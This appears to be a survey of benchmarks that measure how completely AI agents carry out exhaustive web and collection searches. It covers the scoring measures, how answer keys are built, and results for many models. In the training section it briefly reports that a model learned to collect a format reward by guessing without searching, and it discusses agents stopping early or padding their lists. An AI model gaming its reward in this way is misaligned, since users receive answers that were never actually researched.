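# Benchmarks for exhaustive search and full-input aggregation by AI agents

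## Exhaustive tasks and how completeness is measured

An exhaustive task is one whose correct result contains every item that meets a stated condition, and no others. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) gives two examples: a physician searching the medical literature for all drugs associated with a particular adverse reaction, and a paralegal looking for all court opinions that refer to a given set of cases. People now give such work to AI systems, and researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method) to measure how complete the results are. Closely related benchmarks test whether a system can take all of a long text into account, for instance to count something that recurs throughout it.

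*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang et al., 2025) asks an AI system for a table of every concert on Taylor Swift's tours between January 1, 2010 and May 1, 2025, with the date, the concert's name, the country, the city and the venue. It scores the output against an answer key, a reference table that other papers call the gold set or the ground truth. The answer key has 533 rows, from Brisbane on February 4, 2010 to Vancouver on December 8, 2024. Any single concert is easy to look up. The task is hard because there are so many concerts, and because nothing in a list of 500 shows that 33 are missing.

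BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark, consists of 1,266 questions that are hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to verify. A sample question in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) asks for the name of a short-lived 1990s television series, given facts about three of its actors. The search can stop once a title fits all the clues, because the question has only one answer. In the concert task, a system that has found all 533 concerts still has to establish that there are no others.

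### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program that receives text and generates new text in response. It handles both as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token is about 3.5 English characters for the company's Claude models. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take in at once. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives a window of 1,000,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5, which works out to about 3.5 million characters. The paper adds that a model's reasoning often deteriorates well before the input reaches the limit.

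An agent is an application that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a language model and executing the actions the model requests. Each request, such as to search the web, open a page or run code, is a tool call. The agent adds the result of each call to the model's next input. In the design that Tirmazi and colleagues describe, which most popular agents share, this loop ends when the model returns a response with no tool call. The model's output therefore determines when a search ends. This can lead to early stopping, which means ending a search before finding every qualifying item (an entity, document or fact that meets the task's condition).

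An agent can also find an item and then lose it. When search results no longer fit in the context window, the agent replaces them with a summary or a selection, which is called compaction. The model then no longer has access to anything left out. Tirmazi and colleagues tested a compaction service offered by Anthropic. They had it compact a context containing 15,000 items, then asked whether particular items had been included. The answers were close to random guesses, even though the instructions stated that the compacted text would be used only for such questions. The test shows that compaction can lose items, but it doesn't give a loss rate for ordinary tasks, such as compiling a concert list, which involve far fewer items.

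The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, its memory and the loop, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Some harnesses let a lead agent start sub-agents, which are further model instances that each have their own context and do part of the task. For the concert table, a lead agent could assign each tour to a different sub-agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. A score therefore applies to a model in a specific harness, such as Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, and the same model may do better or worse in another harness.

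### Scoring an output against the answer key

An evaluator scores a list by comparing $S$, the set of items the agent submitted, with $G$, the set of items in the answer key. Precision is the share of submitted items that are in the key. Recall is the share of the key's items that the agent submitted.

$$P = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|} \qquad R = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, a benchmark of 900 web research questions, use these definitions and rank agents by F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

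$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2\,|S \cap G|}{|S| + |G|}$$

According to the textbook page *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, all three are set-based measures, so the order of the items does not affect the score. Search engines need other measures because their users care which result comes first.

If the answer key has 20 items and an agent returns 16, of which 15 are correct, precision is 15/16 (93.75%), recall is 15/20 (75%), and F1 is 30/36 (83.3%). Whole-task success is the share of tasks whose output matches the key exactly. This output counts as a failure because it omits five items and includes one that does not belong.

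The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures. An agent that returns just one of the 20 correct items, and nothing else, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%. The ordinary average of these is 52.5%, but F1 is 9.5%. An agent that returns all 20 items along with 180 wrong ones also scores low, with a recall of 100%, a precision of 10%, and an F1 of 18.2%. Adding doubtful items in the hope of catching a few more correct ones is called over-retrieval.

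Tables need more than one F1 because an agent can find the right item but get its details wrong. Suppose the 20 items are concerts in a table with columns for date, city and venue, where the date identifies the row. Of the agent's 16 rows, 15 have a date that is in the key. Twelve of those rows are entirely correct, and three have the wrong venue. The remaining row is a concert that never took place, and none of its three cells matches the key. The key has 60 cells and the output has 48, of which 42 are correct (36 in the twelve correct rows and six in the three rows with a wrong venue).

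| Measure | What counts as right | Right | Returned | In the key | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership F1 | the concert's date | 15 | 16 | 20 | 93.75% | 75% | 83.3% |
| Cell F1 | a single cell | 42 | 48 | 60 | 87.5% | 70% | 77.8% |
| Row F1 | a row with every cell right | 12 | 16 | 20 | 75% | 60% | 66.7% |

Just three wrong venues put row F1 almost 17 points below membership F1. The gap widens as a table gains columns, because each new column adds a value that could make the row wrong. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026), a benchmark of 228 Korean tables, reports a membership F1 of 92.8 and a row F1 of 53.7.

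Papers name these measures inconsistently, so comparing their scores requires checking what each one counts. The "item-level F1" of Wong and colleagues counts cells, while Jeong's "Item-F1" counts row keys and is therefore a membership F1. Jeong's cell measure, Column-F1, covers only the rows that the agent found. In the example, those 15 rows have 30 cells besides the dates, and 27 of them, or 90%, are right. The cell F1 is lower, at 77.8%, mostly because it also counts the five missing concerts against the agent.

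Before doing any of this arithmetic, the evaluator must decide which answers count as the same. A program that compares text character by character would reject "12,742 km" where the key has "12742", a case Jeong encountered. In the concert task, Wong and colleagues require an exact match for the date. For the city and venue, they use a model judge, a language model that decides whether an answer matches the key.

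### Coverage and recall

Recall is a property of the output, while coverage is the share of the input or collection that the model read during its search. Coverage is often a poor guide to recall.

Zhang and colleagues gave agents closed collections of documents and tracked how much of the text appeared in tool results, where the model could read it. One task was to find every contradiction in a collection of 290,956 documents, each pairing a statement with a passage. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, running in Codex, printed 295 of the documents, wrote filtering rules based on cues in negations, numbers, actions and dates, and ran the rules as a program over the whole collection. It then inspected samples of the matches and refined the rules over several rounds. Zhang and colleagues class a document as "never shown" if none of its unique five-word sequences appeared in a tool result. In a run on the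 full collection, 287,809 documents, or 98.9%, were never shown. The agent still found 2,057 correct answers, 1,523 of them in documents that were never shown.

A model can therefore find many items it has not read if it can write a program to search for them, but how well this works depends on the condition. Some conditions correspond to a pattern in the wording, such as a person's name followed by "was educated at" and the name of a college, and a program can find the matches while the model reads almost nothing. The rules did poorly on contradiction, which depends on meaning. The collection holds about 11,600 contradictory pairs, so 2,057 answers amount to a recall of under 18%.

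By contrast, Zhang and colleagues built a baseline that covered every document by passing each one to GPT-6-Luna, a cheaper and weaker model, which judged whether it qualified. Averaged over ten tasks, recall was 80.8% and precision 43.5%, so the baseline missed about a fifth of the qualifying documents despite reading them, and more than half of what it returned was counted as wrong. The true precision may be somewhat higher because the labels come from older datasets, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge may omit valid answers. Even so, a model can misjudge a document it has read, and more reading by the same model is not certain to correct the error.

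### Four kinds of task

Coverage is a fraction whose denominator can be counted for a collection of files but not for the open web. Exhaustive tasks differ in whether the agent can know the boundary of its search, which affects how the agent can fail and what an evaluator can measure.

The concert request belongs to the benchmarks that ask for a table from the web. Some of these requests fix the number of rows, so an agent can count its rows and notice a gap. One task from Wong and colleagues asks for admission requirements at the Ivy League universities and Australia's Group of Eight, which makes eight rows for each group. Jeong asks for the elected head of each of 17 Korean provinces in two successive elections, which makes 34 rows. The concert request does not give a number, so the agent has to work out the extent of the set from the pages it finds. Even when the rows are known, the agent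 may not know where to find the values for the cells. In the Korean task, each winner's age is not on the page with the results, and the agent has to look for it elsewhere.

Other web benchmarks require only a list of answers, usually ones that meet several conditions. One question in *DeepSearchQA* is for all countries with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. An agent can check every country, because the World Bank covers a finite number of them. But Gupta and colleagues also have in mind requests such as listing every clinical trial of an mRNA vaccine that began in 2024, where the agent may have to combine many sources, none of them complete. When another search brings up nothing new, the agent has to decide between "I have not found it yet" and "It does not exist".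 It will stop too early if it wrongly concludes that nothing is left to find, and if it wrongly assumes there is more, it will keep searching or pad its list.

A fixed collection removes that uncertainty. The ten collections in *MExAS* range from 4,676 to 290,956 documents, of which between 3.7% and 8.4% qualify for any one question. All the documents are in the agent's workspace and labeled, so the agent can count the ones it has not opened, and the evaluator can measure recall and coverage exactly and estimate what the agent spent. The difficulty is the collections' size. The longest has 52.3 million tokens, more than fifty times the context window of Claude Fable 5. The agent has to either pay to read everything in portions or rely on a filter.

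In an aggregation task, a model computes a count, a comparison or a trend from many parts of a long text. The whole text is already in its input, so it has nothing to search for. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) combines many short texts into one input, such as messages to classify by sentiment. The model must then say which class is the most frequent or how many texts belong to a class. The input does not give each text's class, so the model has to classify every text, which is easy, and then count. Some questions depend on every line, whereas in the usual test of long inputs a small part of the text holds the answer and the rest is noise. The output is a number, a date or a label, so an evaluator cannot compute recall from it. The only sign of an overlooked text is a wrong total, and even that disappears when errors cancel out. For example, a model that misses one positive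 message and counts one negative message as positive still reports the right number of positive messages.

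## Why most agent benchmarks ask for one short answer

Few tests of search agents use exhaustive tasks so far. *GISA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own benchmark of 373 web queries with seven earlier ones, counting the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp as one. Four of the seven accept only a single item as an answer. GAIA, a 2023 test of general-purpose assistants, accepts single items and lists. Only WideSearch and a benchmark that combines it with BrowseComp require a table.

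### Hard to find, easy to check

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier et al., 2023) compares a good test question to proof of work, in which a computer must solve a problem whose solution is hard to find but easy to check. A GAIA question may require a web browser, a spreadsheet and many steps, but the answer is usually a number or a few words, which a program can compare with the key. One of the easier questions asks how many patients enrolled in a certain acne trial, and the answer is 90. Mialon and colleagues saw problems with using either people or models to grade longer outputs. Human grading becomes less feasible as outputs get longer and more difficult, and a model judge has its own biases and depends on a model stronger than the one being tested.

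According to *LakeQA* (2026), each BrowseComp question writer started from a known fact and added conditions until that fact was the only answer. The writer also checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal it. The grader only has to compare the agent's answer with the original fact.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) took the same approach to 2,500 expert-level academic questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*. About a quarter are multiple-choice and the rest have short answers. The submission rules prohibited open-ended questions. The team acknowledges that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself show that a model can do research autonomously.

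A single answer also leaves little room for dispute if the question is narrow enough. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Writers had to ask in which city or at which company Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both correct answers to "where". A second person answered each question independently, and the team kept only the questions on which the two agreed. A model grades the responses, and when the team checked 300 of its grades, they disagreed with two.

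Establishing that an answer is unique takes work. A question writer who starts from one television series knows that it fits the clues, but not whether another series also does. For *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), the Chinese version, several AI agents attempted 404 candidate questions, and annotators checked whether any of the agents' other answers also fit. They discarded 115 questions, more than a quarter, as ambiguous. Even a single-answer key therefore implies that the list of correct answers is complete. Some of SimpleQA's errors are questions with more than one correct answer. One asks when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition, which happened in both 2014 and 2015.

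Narrowing a question until it has one answer can also make it unlike anything a person would ask. Mialon and colleagues concede that some GAIA questions have so many details that they seem unnatural. Zhu and colleagues argue that some questions built backward from an answer may be impossible to solve by searching forward from the clues. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark with 300 verified questions, still requires each answer to be short, unique, stable over time and easy to verify.

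### Needles in long inputs

Tests of long inputs have a similar history. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the evaluator hides a fact in a long text and asks the model to find it. The evaluator knows the answer in advance and can make the text any length.

Bertsch and colleagues explain that such tests are common because summaries are harder to score. A good summary draws on the whole text, but it is long, and judgments of its quality are subjective. Of the five earlier benchmarks they compare, all but the one that uses summaries are easy to score. Two of the others, MRCR and BABILong, never require the full input. MRCR includes requests such as finding the second poem on a given topic, and BABILong scatters small updates about a situation through novels from Project Gutenberg.

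In a needle test, all of the text except the hidden fact is irrelevant. A perfect score shows that the model can find a fact wherever the evaluator puts it, but not that it could keep track of a thousand facts spread over the same text.

### What the format rewards

When the answer key has one item and the agent submits one answer, precision, recall and F1 are all 1 if the answer is right and all 0 if it is wrong. If the agent submits $n$ different answers and one of them is right, its F1 is $2/(n+1)$, or about 0.67 for two answers and 0.5 for three. SimpleQA is stricter. When asked which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, a model that replies "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" gets no credit, even though Weghorst is the correct answer.

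The best policy is then to commit to one answer and stop searching once it is confirmed. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* describes an agent, ODR+, whose harness has such a rule in its code. ODR+ splits a BrowseComp question into sub-questions and works through them in a loop, which ends as soon as the model reports an answer with more than low confidence. It solved 10% of 60 test questions, while the system it was based on solved none, so the rule did not prevent an improvement. In the concert task, however, the same rule would let the agent stop at the first list in which the model had more than low confidence.

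Finding one answer is also easier when several pages contain it. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for 830 of the BrowseComp questions. An average of 2.9 documents contain the answer to each question, and the agent needs only one of them. If three documents contain the answer and the agent has an independent 50% chance of finding each, it will find at least one 87.5% of the time, but on average it will find only half of them.

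Single-answer tests do penalize giving up too soon. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) analyzes 63 failures of a web-search agent on the BrowseComp-Plus questions. In 33 of them, the agent found no source that met every condition and declined to answer. In the others, it gave a wrong answer, such as one that fit only some of the clues. A more persistent agent might have avoided both kinds of failure. But the score cannot measure persistence after the first correct answer, because there is nothing else to find.

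Gupta and colleagues argue that the single-answer format encourages "precision-first" searches for one well-supported item, when many real research tasks need exhaustive searches. They also credit the format with isolating core skills such as navigation and search strategy. The scoring does create the incentive they describe, but whether agents search less thoroughly as a result depends on how developers build and train them.

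### What a complete answer costs

Exhaustive benchmarks are rarer partly because their answer keys are harder to make. Jeong points out that certifying that a table is complete and every cell is correct takes far more work than checking one answer. One reason is that errors accumulate. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. If each entry independently had the same risk of error, a key with 46 entries, the average for a table in *GISA*, would have only about a 25% chance of being free of errors.

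Published labor figures do not show how much more work a long answer key takes than a short one, because teams check their keys differently. Mialon and colleagues estimate two hours of annotator time per question, which includes the time two more people spend answering it from scratch. Zhu and colleagues report just over an hour per query, even though about two-thirds of their queries require tables. But their reviewers start with the first annotator's answer and search log and decide how much new searching to do, so they could more easily miss a row that the first annotator overlooked.

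Longer outputs are also harder to grade. The same person or company may appear under several names, and Gupta and colleagues found that agents often fail to merge these duplicates, which lengthens the list and lowers precision.

Answers can also go out of date as the web changes. Wei and colleagues kept SimpleQA's answers stable by choosing facts that are already fixed, such as a character's partner in season 13 of a television series. They disallowed questions that just added "as of 2023", which they considered contrived. But a question about a list of current members often needs such a date. In one example, Jeong asks for all the low-cost airlines flying in Korea as of June 2026 (there were nine) and the size of each fleet. Zhu and colleagues classify 150 of their 373 queries as "live" and have committed to updating the answers every month.

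### Training on checkable answers

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the behavior behind high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires grading a huge number of attempts, so questions with one checkable answer are convenient for training as well as testing.

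Such a reward can work directly against completeness. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, examined MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, and found that 27.6% of its training examples have more than one valid answer. The dataset lists only one, so a model that gives another valid answer gets no credit for it. The team collected the missing answers and introduced a reward based on F1. For an output in the right format with at least one correct answer, it is

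$$R = 1 - \alpha(1 - F_1)$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for leaving out answers or adding wrong ones. A model that gives one of two valid answers has an F1 of 2/3 and loses $\alpha/3$. With this training, a model with 7 billion parameters reached an average F1 of 48.4% on four benchmarks, against 46.2% for ReSearch-32B, a much larger model trained on single answers. The two models differ in more than the reward, and finding a second valid answer is a far smaller task than filling a table with 533 rows. Still, the result shows that developers can reward completeness automatically.

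Other training methods penalize extra searches. *SAAS* (2026) proposes a reward that subtracts $\alpha \max(0, N - N_{\min})$ when the answer is fully correct, where $N$ is the number of searches and $N_{\min}$ is a minimum based on successful attempts. This is sensible for a question with one answer, since further searches cost money and add nothing. But a model that learns to stop there might do the same when compiling a list, where it must keep searching after the first correct item to find the second.

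Rewarding only the final answer may also do little to improve how an agent searches. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) trained two small models on factual questions with a reward for exact matches, and found that this reward alone did not effectively improve the intermediate search steps.

Some more recent training recipes are not restricted to single answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a model judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for partly correct lists. An earlier version included a bonus for putting the answer in the required format, and the model learned to earn it by guessing without searching.

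Training on single answers plausibly teaches models to stop early, but the evidence is indirect. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on single answers and one on lists, and compare their recall on the same exhaustive tasks.

### Short answers that need full coverage

A short answer can still require an exhaustive search. One of the hardest GAIA questions starts from a NASA picture of two astronauts, one of whom appears much smaller. The agent has to identify the smaller astronaut, find that person's NASA Astronaut Group, and say which member of the group spent the least time in space, excluding those who never flew. The answer is "White; 5876", where 5876 is the number of minutes. To be sure of it, the agent has to check the flight time of everyone in the group. One sample question from Phan and colleagues even asks for a complete list of the closed syllables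 in a verse of Psalm 104.

A short-answer question tests coverage much more strictly if it asks for a count than if it asks for the largest item, provided the agent cannot get the count some other way. Suppose that 20 items qualify and that an agent has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, adds no wrong items and gets every detail right. It will answer "Which is the largest?" correctly 90% of the time, because it only has to find that item, but it will answer "How many are there?" correctly only about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$), because it has to find all 20.

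An agent can often answer a question about a total without an exhaustive search. Zhu and colleagues asked for a table of all South Korean presidents showing whether each one declared martial law, rather than asking how many presidents the country has had, because search results often display that total. Chen and colleagues describe a question about how many publications an author has, which an agent could answer by finding the author's web page and counting the seven entries. Oolong's questions about combined short texts largely avoid this problem because the totals apply only to inputs that the researchers assembled.

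A short answer also gives little indication of what went wrong. Gupta and colleagues asked which EU country without a Mediterranean coast transported the least freight in 2022, counting only countries that used all five of air, sea, inland waterways, rail and road. Google's Gemini Deep Research agent identified every qualifying country, but it estimated the quantities instead of finding them and ranked the countries incorrectly. Its final answer alone would not show whether it had made this mistake or overlooked half the countries.

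### Single-answer scores as a predictor

If single-answer scores predicted performance on exhaustive tasks, developers could rely on the cheaper tests. A related question, which Wei and colleagues call open, is whether models that are good at short factual answers are also good at long responses containing many facts.

Two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, appear in the results for both BrowseComp-Plus (Chen and colleagues) and DeepSearchQA (Gupta and colleagues). With the better of two search tools, GPT-5 answered 70.1% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash 33.0%. On DeepSearchQA their F1 scores were 73.2% and 43.0%. GPT-5 ranks higher on both, but the two models are so far apart that this doesn't show much about how closer competitors would rank. The comparison is also limited because DeepSearchQA includes some single-answer questions.

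*GISA*, whose answers include single items, sets, lists and tables, suggests that agents can be better at finding one answer than at finding a complete set. The best model matched the answer key exactly on only 19.3% of queries, and performance was notably worse on tasks that required comprehensive information gathering. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, since a longer answer has more chances for a mismatch.

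A better test would run many systems on both kinds of task under the same conditions. *AgentFugue* (2026) uses both BrowseComp and WideSearch, and describes a difference between them that gives a reason to expect different rankings. In BrowseComp, an agent follows links and reconciles conflicting evidence until it can commit to one answer, while in WideSearch it has to run many partly independent searches, keep the results organized and avoid leaving anything out.

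## Web benchmarks that ask for a complete table

WideSearch gives an agent a question and a set of column headings, and the agent has to return the completed table. In the task on admission to the Ivy League and Group of Eight universities, the headings are country, university, alliance and minimum GPA (grade point average). Wong and colleagues divide such a task into identifying all the entities (here 16 universities), which form the rows, and then filling in the remaining columns for each one. Because the headings define a complete entry in advance, a program can compare the output with the answer key cell by cell.

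The ByteDance team started from real users' questions and rewrote them to remove ambiguities. It discarded any question that a model could answer completely without searching, and any that a person could finish in under ten minutes or with fewer than ten web pages. That left 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, on 18 topics. The English tables average 939 cells and the Chinese ones 2,001. Only two of the 200 tables have fewer than 100 cells, and nine have more than 5,000.

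To measure the effort involved, the team had 30 people do 100 of the tasks. Two people did each task independently, and the team kept the more accurate person's figures. On average, people spent 2.33 hours on a task and consulted 44 web pages. The time was almost the same in both languages. The page count includes pages people opened to double-check a fact, so it is not the minimum needed to complete a task.

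### The 2025 results

Wong and colleagues tested models in a deliberately simple harness with two tools, one for searching the web and one for reading a page. They also tested the web-browsing modes of three commercial assistants. The table shows some of their results as percentages. Figures for AI systems are averaged over four runs of each task.

| System | Whole-task success | Row F1 | Cell F1 |
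|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, single agent | 4.5 | 34.0 | 52.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, single agent | 2.3 | 31.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single agent | 1.5 | 30.0 | 51.0 |
| Kimi K2, single agent | 1.1 | 29.7 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, single agent | 0.4 | 20.7 | 41.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, commercial assistant | 4.3 | 36.6 | 59.1 |
| OpenAI o3, commercial assistant | 3.0 | 23.9 | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, commercial assistant | 2.5 | 24.1 | 48.4 |
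| One person working alone | 20.0 | 69.2 | 82.4 |

All of these systems got a large share of the cells right but almost never produced a fully correct table. The ranking of the models depends on the measure. Among the single agents, o3 completed the most tables correctly, but Claude Sonnet 4's cell F1 was about five points higher. Commercial products did not reliably outperform the same models in the simple harness. Gemini 2.5 Pro's cell F1 was eight points higher in Google's assistant, while o3's was seven points lower in OpenAI's.

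The table omits products sold specifically for long research tasks. Wong and colleagues meant to include them, but these products often returned a long report containing several tables instead of the single table requested, and a program could not score such reports.

The models also did much less work than the people. In a typical task, o3 ran about 13 searches and opened six pages, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ran seven searches and opened fewer than two. The search tool returned a summary of each page it found, so the models saw more sources than they opened. Even so, two or three opened pages seem too few to support a table with a thousand cells.

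The human baseline rests on a small sample. Ten people each did two tasks alone, with no time limit and any tools they liked, including AI assistants. They got four of the 20 tables exactly right. With so few tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. Because the participants could use AI, the baseline also isn't strictly a comparison of people with AI. Wong and colleagues add that several people who check one another's work can succeed nearly 100% of the time. They base this on how their annotators built the answer keys, which is good evidence that the tasks can be done but doesn't independently measure how well groups do them.

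The best result is given as 5% in the preprint of September 2025 and 7% in the version that Wong and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026. The earlier figure comes from a run in which o3 could start sub-agents (5.1%). The later one comes from OpenAI's GPT-5, which was added for the conference version and completed 6.9% of the tables as a single agent and 7.3% with sub-agents, again averaged over four runs. The figures for the older systems did not change.

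Those averages are safer to quote than the best-of-four figures, which differ between sources. In the preprint, Claude Sonnet 4 as a single agent completed 5.0% of the tables at least once in four runs. Wong and colleagues' online leaderboard lists 9.0% for the same measure, although the averages in the two sources match.

### WideSearch scores in 2026

The 2025 scores are out of date, but newer ones are hard to compare with them because many developers report only cell F1. OpenRouter, which offers access to many models through one interface, uses the tasks of Wong and colleagues to compare search engines, and an example it published shows how much cell F1 can leave out. The task asks for all the abortion clinics that operated in 2024 within 65 miles of an address in Fresno, California, with the county, address, phone number and Saturday hours of each. The answer key lists six clinics. The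 model found three and gave the wrong Saturday hours for one of them.

The output therefore had 15 cells, 14 of them correct, while the key had 30. Precision was 93.3%, recall 46.7% and cell F1 62.2%. This cell F1 is higher than any single agent's average in the 2025 table, even though the output left out half the clinics. Row F1 was 44.4% because two rows were entirely correct.

A cell F1 score also means little without details of the harness. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, gives 72.8% for a single agent and 79.0% for the same model with sub-agents. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that reached a cell F1 of 80.3% and, more usefully, a row F1 of 56.5%. The best earlier results in its comparison were 76.0% and 54.5% respectively. The model card for *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's next major model, gives scores for BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA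 but not for WideSearch.

OpenRouter's leaderboard is more informative because it includes the share of complete tables and uses the same harness for every model. The models see only excerpts from search results and cannot open pages or run code. OpenRouter cautions that these limits make its scores lower than those of full agents. The results below are from a November 2026 snapshot, with one attempt per task, Perplexity as the search engine, and up to 25 search turns.

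| Model | Cell F1 (%) | Complete tables (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.0 | 21.0 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.4 | 22.0 | $0.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.1 | 20.0 | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2 | 20.2 | $2.14 |

In an August 2026 run, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as people working alone on both measures (82.4% and 20%). It took a little over two minutes per task, while people took more than two hours. GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 17 cents. The other human score, a row F1 of 69.2%, is still well above *SearchOS-V1*'s 56.5%.

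The comparison with 2025 is inexact, partly because the leading runs cover only 100 of the 200 tasks. The best run over all 200, by GPT-5.6 Sol with a different search engine, had a cell F1 of 80.6% and completed 16.5% of the tables. With the same model and budget, cell F1 ranged from 77.4% to 84.0% depending on the search engine, and the share of complete tables ranged from 11.6% to 21.0%. Some of the progress since o3 may therefore be due to the search engine.

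Models may also have memorized some answers, since the questions are public. OpenRouter warns that this may inflate scores over time. GPT-5.6 Sol reached a cell F1 of 79.8% with a budget of only one search turn. It may have supplied many of the correct cells from memory, although a good excerpt from a list page could also fill many rows. Raising the budget from one turn to 25 added only four points of cell F1, but increased the share of complete tables from 13% to 21%.

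Claude Opus 5's results show why both measures are needed. It scored 16 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on cell F1 but completed almost the same share of tables. One possible explanation is that it returned no usable table for some tasks, which would score zero and lower its average without affecting the tables it got right.

### Hiding what the table is about

A WideSearch question names its subject, such as Taylor Swift or the Ivy League. *DeepWideSearch*, a benchmark from Alibaba published in October 2025, makes the agent work out the subject first. Building such tasks from scratch would take a great deal of labor, so Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) converted existing ones in two ways, producing 220 tasks in English and Chinese.

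Eighty-five of the tasks began as single-answer questions, and each answer became the subject of a table. One BrowseComp-ZH question describes a Chinese athlete who was the first in his discipline to defend a title at a major competition and the first Olympic men's singles champion after a rule change. The answer is the badminton player Lin Dan, and the converted task is to compile his competition record from 2010 to 2020, with the date, tournament, level, event, result and match details. An agent that identifies the wrong athlete can fill in the whole table and get every entry wrong.

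The other 135 tasks started from WideSearch questions. A model picked out the main entity in each question, and a web agent collected information about it from official sites. This information yielded a sub-question with exactly one answer, which took an agent at least one more search to find. Claude Sonnet 4 merged the sub-question into the original request, and seven annotators checked and revised the result. The concert task, for example, might then ask for every show by a singer whom the question describes but doesn't name. The advantage of this method is that the existing answer key still applies.

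According to Lan and colleagues, an agent needs 4.21 steps on average to identify the subject, compared with 1.24 in WideSearch. They report an average table size of 414 cells, compared with 451 for WideSearch. The WideSearch figure can't be right if the size distribution that Wong and colleagues published is correct, because the average would be about 750 cells even if every table were at the bottom of its size range.

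The headline success rate of 2.39% is the average over four runs of the best system tested, the open-source harness WebSailor running Claude Sonnet 4. That system had a row F1 of 16.9% and a cell F1 of 32.9%, and cost about $1.40 per question. Across GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without a harness, the average success rate was 0.74%. These models date from 2025, so the figures do not describe current systems.

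The two kinds of task differ greatly in difficulty. The next table gives averages over the same three models, with and without a harness, as percentages. Lan and colleagues call membership F1 "Column F1".

| Origin of the task | Subject identified | Membership F1 | Cell F1 | Whole-task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer question | 33.3 | 13.7 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| WideSearch question | 88.8 | 46.0 | 34.8 | 1.2 |

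Adding a reasoning step to a table task does not necessarily make that step the hard part. In the converted WideSearch tasks, the systems usually identified the subject but still recovered fewer than half the rows by the membership measure. In the tasks made from single-answer questions, however, they failed to identify the subject two times out of three.

Much of the credit on this benchmark evidently goes to facts that a model already knows. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a cell F1 of 32.1% with no tools, almost equal to the best agent. In the three harnesses its score fell to between 18.5% and 28.8%, partly because it often returned malformed tables or made faulty tool calls. The filter that Wong and colleagues used would not prevent credit for remembered facts, since it removed only questions that a model could answer completely from memory. It would keep a question if the model remembered only a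 third of the table.

Lan and colleagues concede that agents solve their questions somewhat differently from real ones. Someone who wants Lin Dan's tournament record will normally name him rather than disguise who he is. They explain this type of question with a more natural request, for the ten Chinese electric-car makers with the fastest monthly sales growth and the three best-selling new models of each, with price and range. Nothing in that request is disguised, and the agent has to compare candidates to work out which companies belong in the table.

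### Wider tables and two-part keys

Jeong deliberately varied the structure of the tables in Ko-WideSearch, published in June 2026. The benchmark's 228 tables fall into 16 categories and have 4,262 rows in total. One source of difficulty is width (the number of columns).

The election task also has a two-part key. In a simple list, a single value, such as an airline's name, identifies each row. Here, each of the 34 rows combines one of 17 provinces with one of two elections. Every row has five other values (the winner's name, party, age and vote share, and the turnout), which makes 170 values besides the keys. The agent must cover every combination of province and election, and a politician who won both times needs two separate rows, with a different age in each.

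| Tier | Tables | Median columns | Tables with a two-part key | Median rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 116 | 3 | 0% | 14 |
| Medium | 67 | 5 | 30% | 16 |
| Hard | 45 | 7 | 100% | 21 |

Jeong tested twenty models in the same harness, with tools to search the Korean web, open a page and find text in it. Each model had one attempt per table and at most thirty rounds of tool use, though it could make several calls in a round. GPT-5.5 came first with a row F1 of 53.7%. Its membership F1 was 92.8%, and it got 19.3% of the tables completely right. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly better at finding the rows (94.6% membership F1) but slightly worse at completing them (51.6% row F1), and it got 15.8% of the tables completely right.

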